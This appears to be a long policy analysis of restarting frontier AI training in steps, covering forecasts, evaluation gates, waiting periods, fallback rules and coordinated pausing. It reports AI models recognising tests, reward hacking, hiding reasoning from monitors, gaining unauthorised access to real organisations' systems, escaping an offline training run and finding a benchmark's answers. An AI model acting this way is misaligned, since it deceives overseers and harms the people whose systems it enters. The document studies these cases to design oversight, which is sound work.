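*Certified Safe* also describes how a regulator could make forecasts part of its approval process. Before any run above 10^26 FLOP, the developer would submit its checkpoint forecasts, along with the model's design, safety measures and security arrangements. Each forecast would have a tolerance range. The regulator would probably refuse the application if it could not verify the reasoning behind the figures.

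If a checkpoint scored outside its forecast range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts pointed to a much more capable model, the developer would also have to strengthen safety and security. In extreme cases the regulator's board could pause the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, with large gains still expected. The board could also pause a run if the revised forecasts would probably not have won approval in the first place.

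These rules give developers a reason to forecast accurately. If they predict too much capability, they take precautions they don't need, and if they predict too little, they risk a pause. They could still protect themselves by giving very wide ranges, which *Certified Safe* would sometimes accept for novel models. In a restart, the authority should therefore look at the upper end of the range. Suppose a developer expects its next model to complete between five and nine stages of a simulated cyberattack, and experts consider eight stages dangerous. The authority should refuse the step, even though the middle of the forecast is only seven.

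A developer's past forecasts show how far to trust its new ones. If it gives ranges that it expects to be right 80% of the time, about 16 of every 20 results should fall inside them. If all 20 do, the ranges may be too wide, while only 10 would suggest that the developer can't predict its own models. But 20 tests at one gate provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests would, because a single change in training methods can move all the scores together.

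The developer also has to forecast a measure that tracks the model's capabilities. Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, follows a fairly regular trend, but Pachocki accepts that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore predict its next model's perplexity almost perfectly and still be surprised by what the model could do.

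*Certified Safe* was designed to license individual models, but the new cap in a restart applies to every developer. One company's forecast gives little information about a rival that uses different methods, so the authority could also require each company to submit its own forecast before using the higher cap.

Before release, the model would have to meet a list of requirements modelled on those for aircraft. *Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to be specific and testable, and for the list to be comprehensive. These aims conflict, because very specific requirements can leave out an important danger while giving an illusion of safety. Aviation regulators add special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Testers at a gate would need the same freedom to add a test when a model did something unexpected, but a developer could reasonably object if the authority used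 it to keep changing the requirements.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply earlier than one tied to release. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

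The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the guidelines. Developers should clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for exploiting loopholes. They should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block progress if this becomes too common. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should test their containment by having checkpoints from frontier runs attack it, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

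The guidelines also recommend that staff record dissents, including accounts of how the plan might fail, and that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all approve the run. After a misalignment incident, the company should investigate the root cause.

Zvi considers this a good list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known problems, and wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. If the authority at a gate counted only successful attempts, it would record a blocked attempt as a clean pass, when the attempt is evidence against the model even though the safeguard worked.

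The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and the people who approve a run all work for the company that wants it. In a restart, the case would also have to cover pre-training, and someone independent would have to approve it. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and then to use by customers. A restart gate would need many of the same documents, plus a forecast for the new size, because it controls how large the next model may be rather than who may use it.

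### Estimating the safety margin

The largest step an authority can safely allow depends on the safety margin. There is no agreed way to estimate this margin, but any method must define a dangerous level of capability, measure the current model's capability, and estimate how much more compute would close the gap.

For example, suppose a simulated cyberattack has ten stages. Experts trace how a real attack would cause harm and conclude that a model that completes nine stages on average would be unacceptable. A developer trains three models with the same methods, at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and they complete an average of two, four and six stages. Each tenfold increase in compute has added two stages. The current model is three stages below the danger level, so at that rate the margin is a 10^1.5, or about 32x, increase in compute.

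Small errors sharply reduce this figure. If the current model could have completed seven stages with better prompts and tools, the margin is 10x. If the experts also set the danger level one stage too high, the margin falls to 3.2x, which even a 4x step would exceed.

Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, and good elicitation takes time. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. *Certified Safe* proposes that testers use the techniques available to people in the model's planned setting. Testers at a gate should go beyond those techniques, because a thief or a careless employee could use the model in a setting nobody planned.

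The margin will also look too large if a model recognises that it is being tested and either behaves unusually well or hides an ability. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that during one experimental training run, the rate at which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from about 2% to 20.6%. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, since it may not write down everything that affects its answer.

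David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company, has said that models might aim for good scores on alignment tests and behave quite differently afterwards, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, but its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence. The authority should measure how often models recognise tests again at each gate, because the rate rose about tenfold within a single run in an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

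Some tests also stop working because models become too good at them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose experts decided that a time horizon of 40 hours was dangerous, and testers could establish only that a model's was at least 16 hours. The danger level would be at most 2.5 times the model's time horizon, and the model might already be above it. Building a harder test takes time, because each person who provides a human time for comparison on a 100-hour task has to work on it full-time for two and a half weeks.

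The margin also depends on abilities growing smoothly between the tested sizes. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a 5x increase in compute. It argues that the risks could therefore change over an increase of 3x or less. The developer in the example tested models ten times apart in size, so it could have missed such a change. Adding a model halfway between each pair would help, but only for abilities that appear below the current cap.

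### How often would a dangerous model pass?

Even a good test sometimes passes a dangerous model. Suppose 5% of the models that reach a gate are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 10 of those pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. That makes 865 passes, 10 of them dangerous:

10 / (10 + 855) = 0.0116, or about 1.2%

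A pass has reduced the chance of danger from 5% to about 1.2%. If the same thing happens at three gates, the chance that at least one of the three approved models is dangerous is:

1 − (1 − 0.0116)^3 = 3.4%

This second calculation assumes that the gates are independent, with a new 5% chance of danger at each and no connection between mistakes, but real gates would not be independent. If the evaluations missed the same danger in all three models for the same reason, the mistakes would occur together, and the chance of at least one would be closer to 1.2%. But three passes in a row would then provide little more reassurance than one.

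Other connections make the figure worse. Larger models are probably more likely to be dangerous. If the initial chance rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%, three passes would leave a chance of about 8.6%. The test could also become less effective as models get better at recognising it. The table shows how the figure changes with the share of dangerous models the test catches, with the other assumptions unchanged.

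| Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after one pass | Chance that at least one of three approved models is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 14.3% |

In the last row, the test fails dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass provides no information about whether a model is dangerous. But nobody knows which row describes a real test. To measure the share of dangerous models a test catches, testers need examples of dangerous models. They can train small models to hide a known ability or misbehave in a known way, then see how many the test finds, but a large model might hide things differently.

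Smaller steps don't solve this problem by themselves. If a 10x step carries a 5% chance of danger, spread evenly over the increase in orders of magnitude, each doubling carries about 1.5%. Ten gates with 2x steps would then leave the same 3.4% chance of approving at least one dangerous model. That model would probably be less far past the danger level, but ten gates produce more false alarms. A developer whose models were all safe would have a 27% chance of failing at least one of three gates and a 65% chance with ten. These figures assume one attempt at each gate. The chance of approving a dangerous model rises if a developer can keep trying until it passes.

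### Who has to prove what?

Test results as uncertain as these often won't show whether the next step is safe, so the rules need a default for inconclusive evidence. Either the cap stays where it is until developers show that the step is safe, or it rises unless the authority shows that the step is dangerous.

This choice makes a large difference in the example. Of the 1,000 models, 135 fail the test, and 40 of those are dangerous, so a model that fails has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. If the authority had to prove that danger was more likely than not, a model that failed could still go on to the next step. If the developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 1%, even a model that passed would be blocked, because its chance of being dangerous is 1.2%.

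There is a reasonable case for making the authority prove danger. Nobody can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability, so a hostile or timid authority could always ask for one more test. Delay also deprives people of the benefits of better models. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that critics have blamed approval regulation for stifling innovation, and that small firms may find the process too expensive.

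The developer has most of the information. It knows how it trained the model, has all the internal results and can run further tests whenever it wants. If it had to prove safety, it would have a reason to share that information and to pay for better tests. If the authority had to prove danger, the developer would gain from tests that were too weak to find any. It would also gain from saturated tests, because a test that could only show a time horizon of at least 16 hours couldn't be used to prove that the model had passed 40 hours. Developers who had to prove safety might select favourable results or even invent them, so the authority would need the power to inspect records and repeat experiments.

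American drug law shows that time limits can partly undo a burden of proof. In 1937 a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Its manufacturer had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. A law passed the next year made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. However, *Certified Safe* recounts that the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, until Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Companies formally had to show that a drug was safe, but they could sell it unless the agency found a reason to object in time. If reviewers at a gate have not reached a decision by their deadline, the compute increase should therefore remain blocked.

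OpenAI's leaders accepted much of the burden in principle when they proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The company similarly says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Neither statement specifies how much evidence would be enough, and the 1% and 50% standards above show how widely the answer could vary.

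After a halt, it makes more sense for developers to bear the burden of proof, because they are asking for the change and a mistaken approval may be much harder to reverse than a mistaken delay. The authority should still publish its standard in advance and give written reasons when it refuses a step. Otherwise, a developer with a safe model could not know what further evidence it needed.

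## How long should the wait between steps be?

If developers have to show that the next step is safe, the wait before it, called the dwell time, must be long enough for the evidence to appear. It has to cover four kinds of work. Testers try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, and then a limited group of people uses the model for ordinary tasks while staff watch for incidents. Developers fix what goes wrong, and independent reviewers check the results and the fixes.

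Some of this work can overlap. Testers can start on checkpoints before training ends, and reviewers can work alongside them. Repairs are harder to overlap with other work because they change the model. If developers retrain the model two months into a three-month observation period, staff have spent those two months observing a different model, so the authority should restart the observation period after any large repair.

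Nobody has established how long each part should take. Suppose, for example, that testing takes two months, observation three, repair one and the final review one. The dwell time is then seven months, and adding a three-month training run puts the steps ten months apart.

### When does waiting slow development?

Whether a ten-month cycle slows development depends on the size of the step. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, the time the largest runs take to grow by a given multiple is:

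months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(5)

For a 10x step this gives 17 months, so 10x steps are slower than the old trend only if they are more than 17 months apart. The table gives this break-even interval for each step size and shows how much of it remains for the dwell time after a training run of three or nine months. Nine months is about the longest run that makes economic sense.

| Step | Break-even interval | Left after a 3-month run | Left after a 9-month run |
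|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 17 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 4x | 10 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 2x | 5 months | 2 months | None |

With the ten-month cycle, 10x steps would raise the cap almost 16x a year, about three times the old rate. Steps of 4x would roughly match the old rate, and steps of 2x would slow growth to 2.3x a year.

Even with a year between 10x steps, the cap would reach 10^30 FLOP more than a year sooner than the old trend would have. The authority could still refuse a step, but if every model passed, the schedule would give people no more time than they had before the halt. An authority that wants more time for safety work has to choose smaller steps or longer waits.

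### What a quiet period can show

Observation is hard to shorten because rare events take time to happen. Suppose serious incidents occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r a month. The chance of seeing none in T months is then:

e^(−rT)

If serious incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r a month, the chance of seeing none in T months is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T months without a serious incident, we can rule out only rates above about 3/T a month with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

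After three months without an incident, staff can rule out only rates above about one incident a month. A model that averages one incident every two months would still have a 22% chance of getting through those three months without one. Ruling out rates above one a year would take three years without an incident, and ruling out rates above one a decade would take thirty. A wait of any practical length can give some assurance about smaller, more frequent failures, but it can't show that a model won't cause a rare catastrophe.

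Limited use weakens the result further. If 1% of the eventual users take part and incidents rise in proportion to use, three months without an incident rule out only rates above 100 a month after full release. Adding users would make the observation more informative but expose more people to any failure. Drug trials handle this problem by staggering doses.

The constant-rate assumption is also doubtful. Users may need months to discover a harmful way of using a model, in which case the early months will have unusually few incidents. A model waiting for a good opportunity to act against its developers might cause no incidents until the opportunity came.

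### How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

The rule of three applies to all incidents that occur, but an authority can count only those that someone has found and reported. In 2026, finding and reporting an incident often took months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three by the next day. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

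On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister said it did not appear to have reached anyone's medical data, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier runs, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its email to a public inbox, and the agency concerned did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

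Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Google had acknowledged this by late September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*.

Delays like these shorten the useful part of the observation period. If every incident takes D months to come to light, an authority that has heard of none after T months knows only that none occurred in the first T − D months. With five months of observation and a three-month delay, only the first two months count, and the authority can use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 1.5 incidents a month. With three months of observation, no months would count. The typical delay may also be longer than the known cases suggest, because they leave out incidents that remain undiscovered.

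Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days looks short by comparison. A 60-day wait starting on 18 June would have ended on 17 August, more than three weeks before the Australian government heard about the breach.

An authority could deal with the late discovery of incidents without adding months to every wait. It could require developers to search their records at the end of each observation period and report anything serious within days. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs within about a day of starting to look, so most of the delay came from not looking sooner. A search would still miss whatever the developer had not recorded.

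Independent review can also be slow to start. Anthropic was still discussing a review with METR when it published its findings, and was still planning one about a month later.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes a longer wait for one use of new models. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ended before using it to conduct or assist AI research, but customers could use it in the meantime. Like Amodei's shorter waiting period, the rule would have to accompany a cap rather than replace it.

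The delay would slow recursive self-improvement. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the developer's researchers could use it to build the next, which would give society more time to respond. Nine months of public use would provide better evidence than three. If nobody found a serious incident in those nine months, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at one every three months.

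The AI Futures Project adds that the rule would have its largest effect if AI systems were about to speed up AI research dramatically, when the danger would be greatest. People who doubt this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Their doubts have some support, as the Institute for Progress reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

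To enforce the delay, auditors would have to inspect what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to evade.

The group developed its proposals in less than a week and examined this one in less depth than some others. It would prefer a well-run system of independent risk assessments, because a fixed delay does not depend on how a model behaves. If a company catches a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, the company should withdraw the model until it has a good solution, even if the nine months end sooner.

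### What a developer gains and risks by waiting

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developed two mathematical models of pacing in October and November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Its risk of causing a catastrophe at any moment, called the hazard, is:

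hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, k is the danger added by each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. When a developer stops to wait, speed falls to zero and the danger from progress disappears. The developer remains exposed to the current model for longer, but S grows and reduces all later danger. The net saving from a month's wait is roughly:

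saving = m × A − w

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total remaining hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting.

Gan takes the main figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Since the chance is 1 − e^(−A), the total hazard ahead is 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to S, which removes about 8.3% of all later danger. The first model's hazard is only about 0.002 a month, so at the start the saving is:

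0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

On these figures, waiting one month would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Waiting a year at the start, and moving the compute for capability research to safety research, would reduce it to 15%. But waiting becomes less useful as models grow more dangerous to operate and less danger remains ahead. After month 15.9, a wait with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

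All of this depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the 8.3% figure so that a year's wait with ordinary safety research would lower the risk to 40%, matching another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 40% is an assumption. If safety research achieved nothing and compute stayed constant, waiting would only add exposure to the danger.

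In the model, however, compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. After a year's wait, the developer has four times as much. It can match its old pace of capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety.

The developer can also use the extra compute to go faster. A year's wait at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. Gan assumes that the danger from progress rises only in proportion to its speed. If it rises more steeply, the stored compute could make the wait harmful, which is the overhang problem. A cap would prevent much of this catching up, so what people learn during the waits has to be the main justification for them in a stepwise restart.

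Gan also asks how long a developer would need if a regulator limited the monthly risk. In the main scenario, safety research must reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive, the work takes 34 months, which is more than the 30 available (18 for development and 12 of permitted delay).

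One policy that Gan examines devotes a year entirely to safety research, then resumes development at the old pace and puts all spare compute into safety. It stays within both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A fixed wait can't guarantee a given level of risk without a reliable lower bound on how productive safety research is, so the gate also has to require evidence that safety has improved.

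The model gives less support to the AI Futures Project's delay on using new AI models for research. In the main scenario, a 21-month delay sets development back by one year, the same as the other rules. When Gan adjusted the rules for ten versions of how safety research might work, the effect of this delay ranged from a 12-point rise in the chance of catastrophe to a 36-point fall. A year's pause near the start, with extra safety research, lowered the chance in every version, by 21 to 68 points. Most of the time added by the research delay comes late, when the current AI model is already dangerous.

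The AI Futures Project has a reason to want more time late in development, since more capable models could help with safety research. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost by the end. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, and the delay could be harmful if models become dangerous sooner than expected. It seems better to have long waits while the permitted models are still fairly safe to operate.

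### Waiting while a rival's compute grows

A country acting alone can delay only so much before it loses its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped development. With 2x steps and the ten-month cycle, each step puts the country nearly five months further behind the old trend, so a year's lead would last for two or three steps.

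An agreement between countries could allow more time between steps, but the agreement becomes harder to maintain as compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If it secretly resumes development when the pause begins, it takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, in 5.7 months, because its compute has grown during the pause while the gap between the countries' models has stayed the same.

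As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months. If the countries instead keep the original monitoring cost but also verify that both are doing the same safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. But if a country needs two months to restart its own development after discovering a breach, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

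Gan chose the values that the countries place on safety and power, so these dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, or 4x a year. That is faster than the 2.5x a year that Pilz and colleagues measured in leading clusters, and slower growth would give an agreement more time. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive advantage, which it may not be if the leader can soon catch up.

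A stepwise restart replaces one long pause with many short ones, so its effect on this problem depends on whether the steps keep up with the growth in compute. At Gan's growth rate, yearly 4x steps would keep up. With yearly 2x steps, a country that broke the agreement after three years would have eight times as much compute relative to the cap as it had at the start. Small steps with long waits therefore require monitoring that improves every year, or an agreement to slow the growth of computing power.

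## What happens when a model fails a gate?

A longer wait gives testers more time to find problems, so the authority must decide in advance what to do when they find one. Writing this fallback rule is hard, partly because most failures may be false alarms. In the earlier example, 135 of 1,000 models failed the test, but only 40 of those were dangerous. If the authority stopped developers after every failure, most of the stops would be unnecessary, but if it let them explain failures away, dangerous models would get through.

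### From a repeat test to a general halt

Suppose the authority has raised the cap from 10^27 to 4x10^27 FLOP, and the first model trained at the new size fails its tests. The table lists the possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Nothing until the new result arrives | A fault in the test, such as a crashed tool, spoiled the first result |
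| Hold the cap | Nobody may train above 4x10^27 FLOP | The evidence is inconclusive, or the developer's forecast was badly wrong |
| Restrict the model | The developer withdraws it or limits its use | This model misbehaves, or its safeguards can't contain what it can do |
| Lower the cap | The largest permitted run falls back to 10^27 FLOP | The cause probably affects any model of this size |
| Halt everyone | All frontier training stops | A model has escaped control, or a safeguard that every developer relies on has failed |

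Because developers bear the burden of proof, any failure stops the cap from rising above its current 4x10^27 FLOP. Harsher responses should depend on what went wrong. Suppose one company rewarded its model for finishing tasks by any means, and the model now ignores instructions. That company can withdraw its model while its rivals continue under the existing cap. But if three companies with different methods all produce models that complete nine stages of the simulated cyberattack, the cause is more likely to be the models' size, and the authority should lower the cap.

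Lowering the cap does not restrict the model that failed, so its developer must do that as well. Better training methods also gradually undo the cut. If they improve 3x a year, a new run at 10^27 FLOP will match the failed model after about 15 months.

A general halt is for failures that leave nobody confident that current training is safe. For example, if testers find a serious flaw in monitoring software that every developer uses, a lower compute cap would not protect against it because smaller runs are exposed too. The authority should be able to order this halt within hours and hold the hearing afterwards.

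### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out five stages for dealing with a failed test. The procedure is meant for developers who are otherwise free to train, but most of it would also work in a stepwise restart.

In the first stage, developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, the second stage begins. The model's developer stops training, fine-tuning and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research that could help others build such models. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so participating developers would also agree not to publish the weights of frontier models.

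In the third stage, other developers learn of the failure and stop the same activities for their own similar models. The developer whose model failed could tell them directly, announce the failure publicly, or tell a third party, such as a shared auditor or a regulator, which would then alert the others. Using a third party may reduce the risk of breaking competition law, because rivals don't have to discuss their plans with one another.

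Alaga and Schuett do not specify what makes two models "similar", which could be their design, size, data or training compute. A stepwise restart offers a partial answer, since the authority can stop every run above the last compute level at which models passed. In the example, runs above 10^27 FLOP would stop and smaller ones would continue. If investigators blamed a particular training method, the authority would also have to stop smaller runs that used it.

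In the fourth stage, the investigation, the developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft and tries to find out why it failed. The developer then makes the model safer and adds controls on its use, preferably under outside supervision.

In the fifth stage, developers resume only when the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. For example, a pause might begin when a model completes eight stages of the simulated cyberattack and end only when it completes no more than six. If both decisions used the same score, a model near that score could pass or fail by chance.

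Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | How others learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The developer tells them | The other developers, through financial penalties | The developers together |
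| Shared auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

They think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be useful and what developers would accept, though they eventually want a legal requirement. A company bound only by contract could pay the penalty and keep training. A stepwise restart run by a government would use the legal requirement, and one run by companies could use the shared auditor.

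Stopping all developers when one fails has mixed effects on incentives. Alaga and Schuett expect it to encourage developers to share safety research, since a rival's failure would stop them too. But a company that failed would have an even stronger reason to hide the result. They also warn that a company might trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold its rivals back if it is leading or to catch up if it is behind. These risks are another reason to have an outsider run the tests.

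### Retries

A developer whose model fails will want to try again. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer may make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

Retries also help developers of safe models, which sometimes fail by bad luck. In the next table, safe models have an assumed 10% chance of failing each attempt.

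| Attempts allowed | Dangerous model passes at least once | Safe model fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost never |

Safe developers get nearly all the benefit of retries from the first two. Further attempts mostly help dangerous models pass. To allow ten attempts and keep a dangerous model's total chance of passing at 5%, the authority would need a test that such a model had only a 0.5% chance of passing each time.

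Real attempts are rarely independent. If a developer resubmits the same model for the same test, the model will probably fail again for the same reason, so ten attempts carry less than a 40% risk. If the developer adjusts the model after each result, the risk could be much higher. A developer could also train ten versions, test them in private and submit only the best one, and the authority would see a single attempt. Developers should therefore have to register every version they test.

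A pass on the second attempt should not cancel the earlier failure. With the test from the earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, 40 dangerous and 95 safe models fail the first time. If all of them take a second, independent test, 8 dangerous and about 86 safe models pass. About 8.6% of the models that pass this second test are therefore dangerous, compared with 5% of all models before any testing. A model that failed once would need to pass three independent tests in a row before its chance of being dangerous fell below 1.2%, the chance for a model that passes its first test.

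A reasonable rule would allow three attempts, require a documented repair before each new one, and base the decision on all the results together. Repeating a test because it was faulty would not count towards the three. But the authority should decide whether the test was faulty before anyone sees the new score, and it should be as willing to throw out a pass from a faulty test as a fail.

### Training a model until it passes

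Each new attempt also needs fresh questions, because developers and models can learn the old ones. In an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent guessed the task might come from a public test of search skills. It found the test's questions and scoring program in a stored copy of the web and looked for the answer there. A high score obtained that way would have been weak evidence of its ability to search.

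Alaga and Schuett recommend private questions, partly secret methods and long evaluations that involve people at several points. The authority can still publish the abilities it tests for and the pass mark, so that developers know the standard they have to meet.

Secrecy is only a partial solution, because a developer can train away the behaviour that failed the gate without removing the underlying cause. Suppose a model lies about its work in 20% of test tasks, and its developer penalises each lie that the test exposes. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to recognise that kind of task and lie elsewhere. To find out which happened, testers could give the developer one set of tasks for the repair and keep another for the gate. If the rate of lying fell to 2% on the first set but only to 15% on the second, the model would mostly have learned to be honest on the repair tasks rather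 than in general.

Dangerous abilities raise a similar problem. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, so that it fails every task in the test even though it can still do them. Anyone who stole the weights might recover the ability with some further training. Testers at the gate should therefore also try to recover the ability, and count the refusal training as a safeguard rather than as proof that the ability is gone.

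Even a correct penalty may not be enough to justify resuming training. In the September run, OpenAI's reward signal penalised the agent's behaviour, according to IANS, but the company still decided not to resume training that model. This is a sensible precedent for a fallback rule that some failures should end a model's training, even if the developer can explain what went wrong.

### What becomes of the failed model's weights?

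Deleting the failed model's weights would prevent their theft or misuse, but it would also destroy the best evidence about the failure. Researchers could not check the developer's explanation or study the fault in a real model. Testers would lose an example of a dangerous model, and they need such examples to measure how often their tests miss one. The developer could also train a similar model again, because it would still have its data, its methods and perhaps earlier checkpoints.

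Keeping the weights sealed is therefore usually better, if security is strong enough. Only approved researchers should have access, on computers without outside connections. Alaga and Schuett suggest that such models might eventually need military-grade protection against hostile states. If the developer cannot provide this protection, the authority should move the weights to a more secure site or order their deletion.

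The developer may also want to build on the failed model. It could return to the base model (the model as it stood after pre-training) and repeat only the later stages of training. This saves a great deal of compute and is reasonable if the fault arose in those stages. But the base model may be part of the cause, so the authority should count the new version as another attempt with the same model unless investigators can show that the fault came from training the developer has discarded.

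The same applies if the developer trains a smaller model on the failed model's answers. A rule that covered only the original weights would not include the smaller model.

### The halts of 2026

Laboratories had no evaluation gates of this kind in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work four times for reasons a fallback rule would have to cover.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Condition for going on | Who decided |
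|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs of Astra's cyber ability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attacks on its own defences | OpenAI |
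| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The release of one model | None announced for this version | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company raised its own standard | Pre-training of its next model, until January 2027 at the earliest | Enough progress on safety, in the company's view | Anthropic |

In each case the company judged its own safeguards, and no outside body approved a restart. None of the stated conditions specified a permitted increase in training compute.

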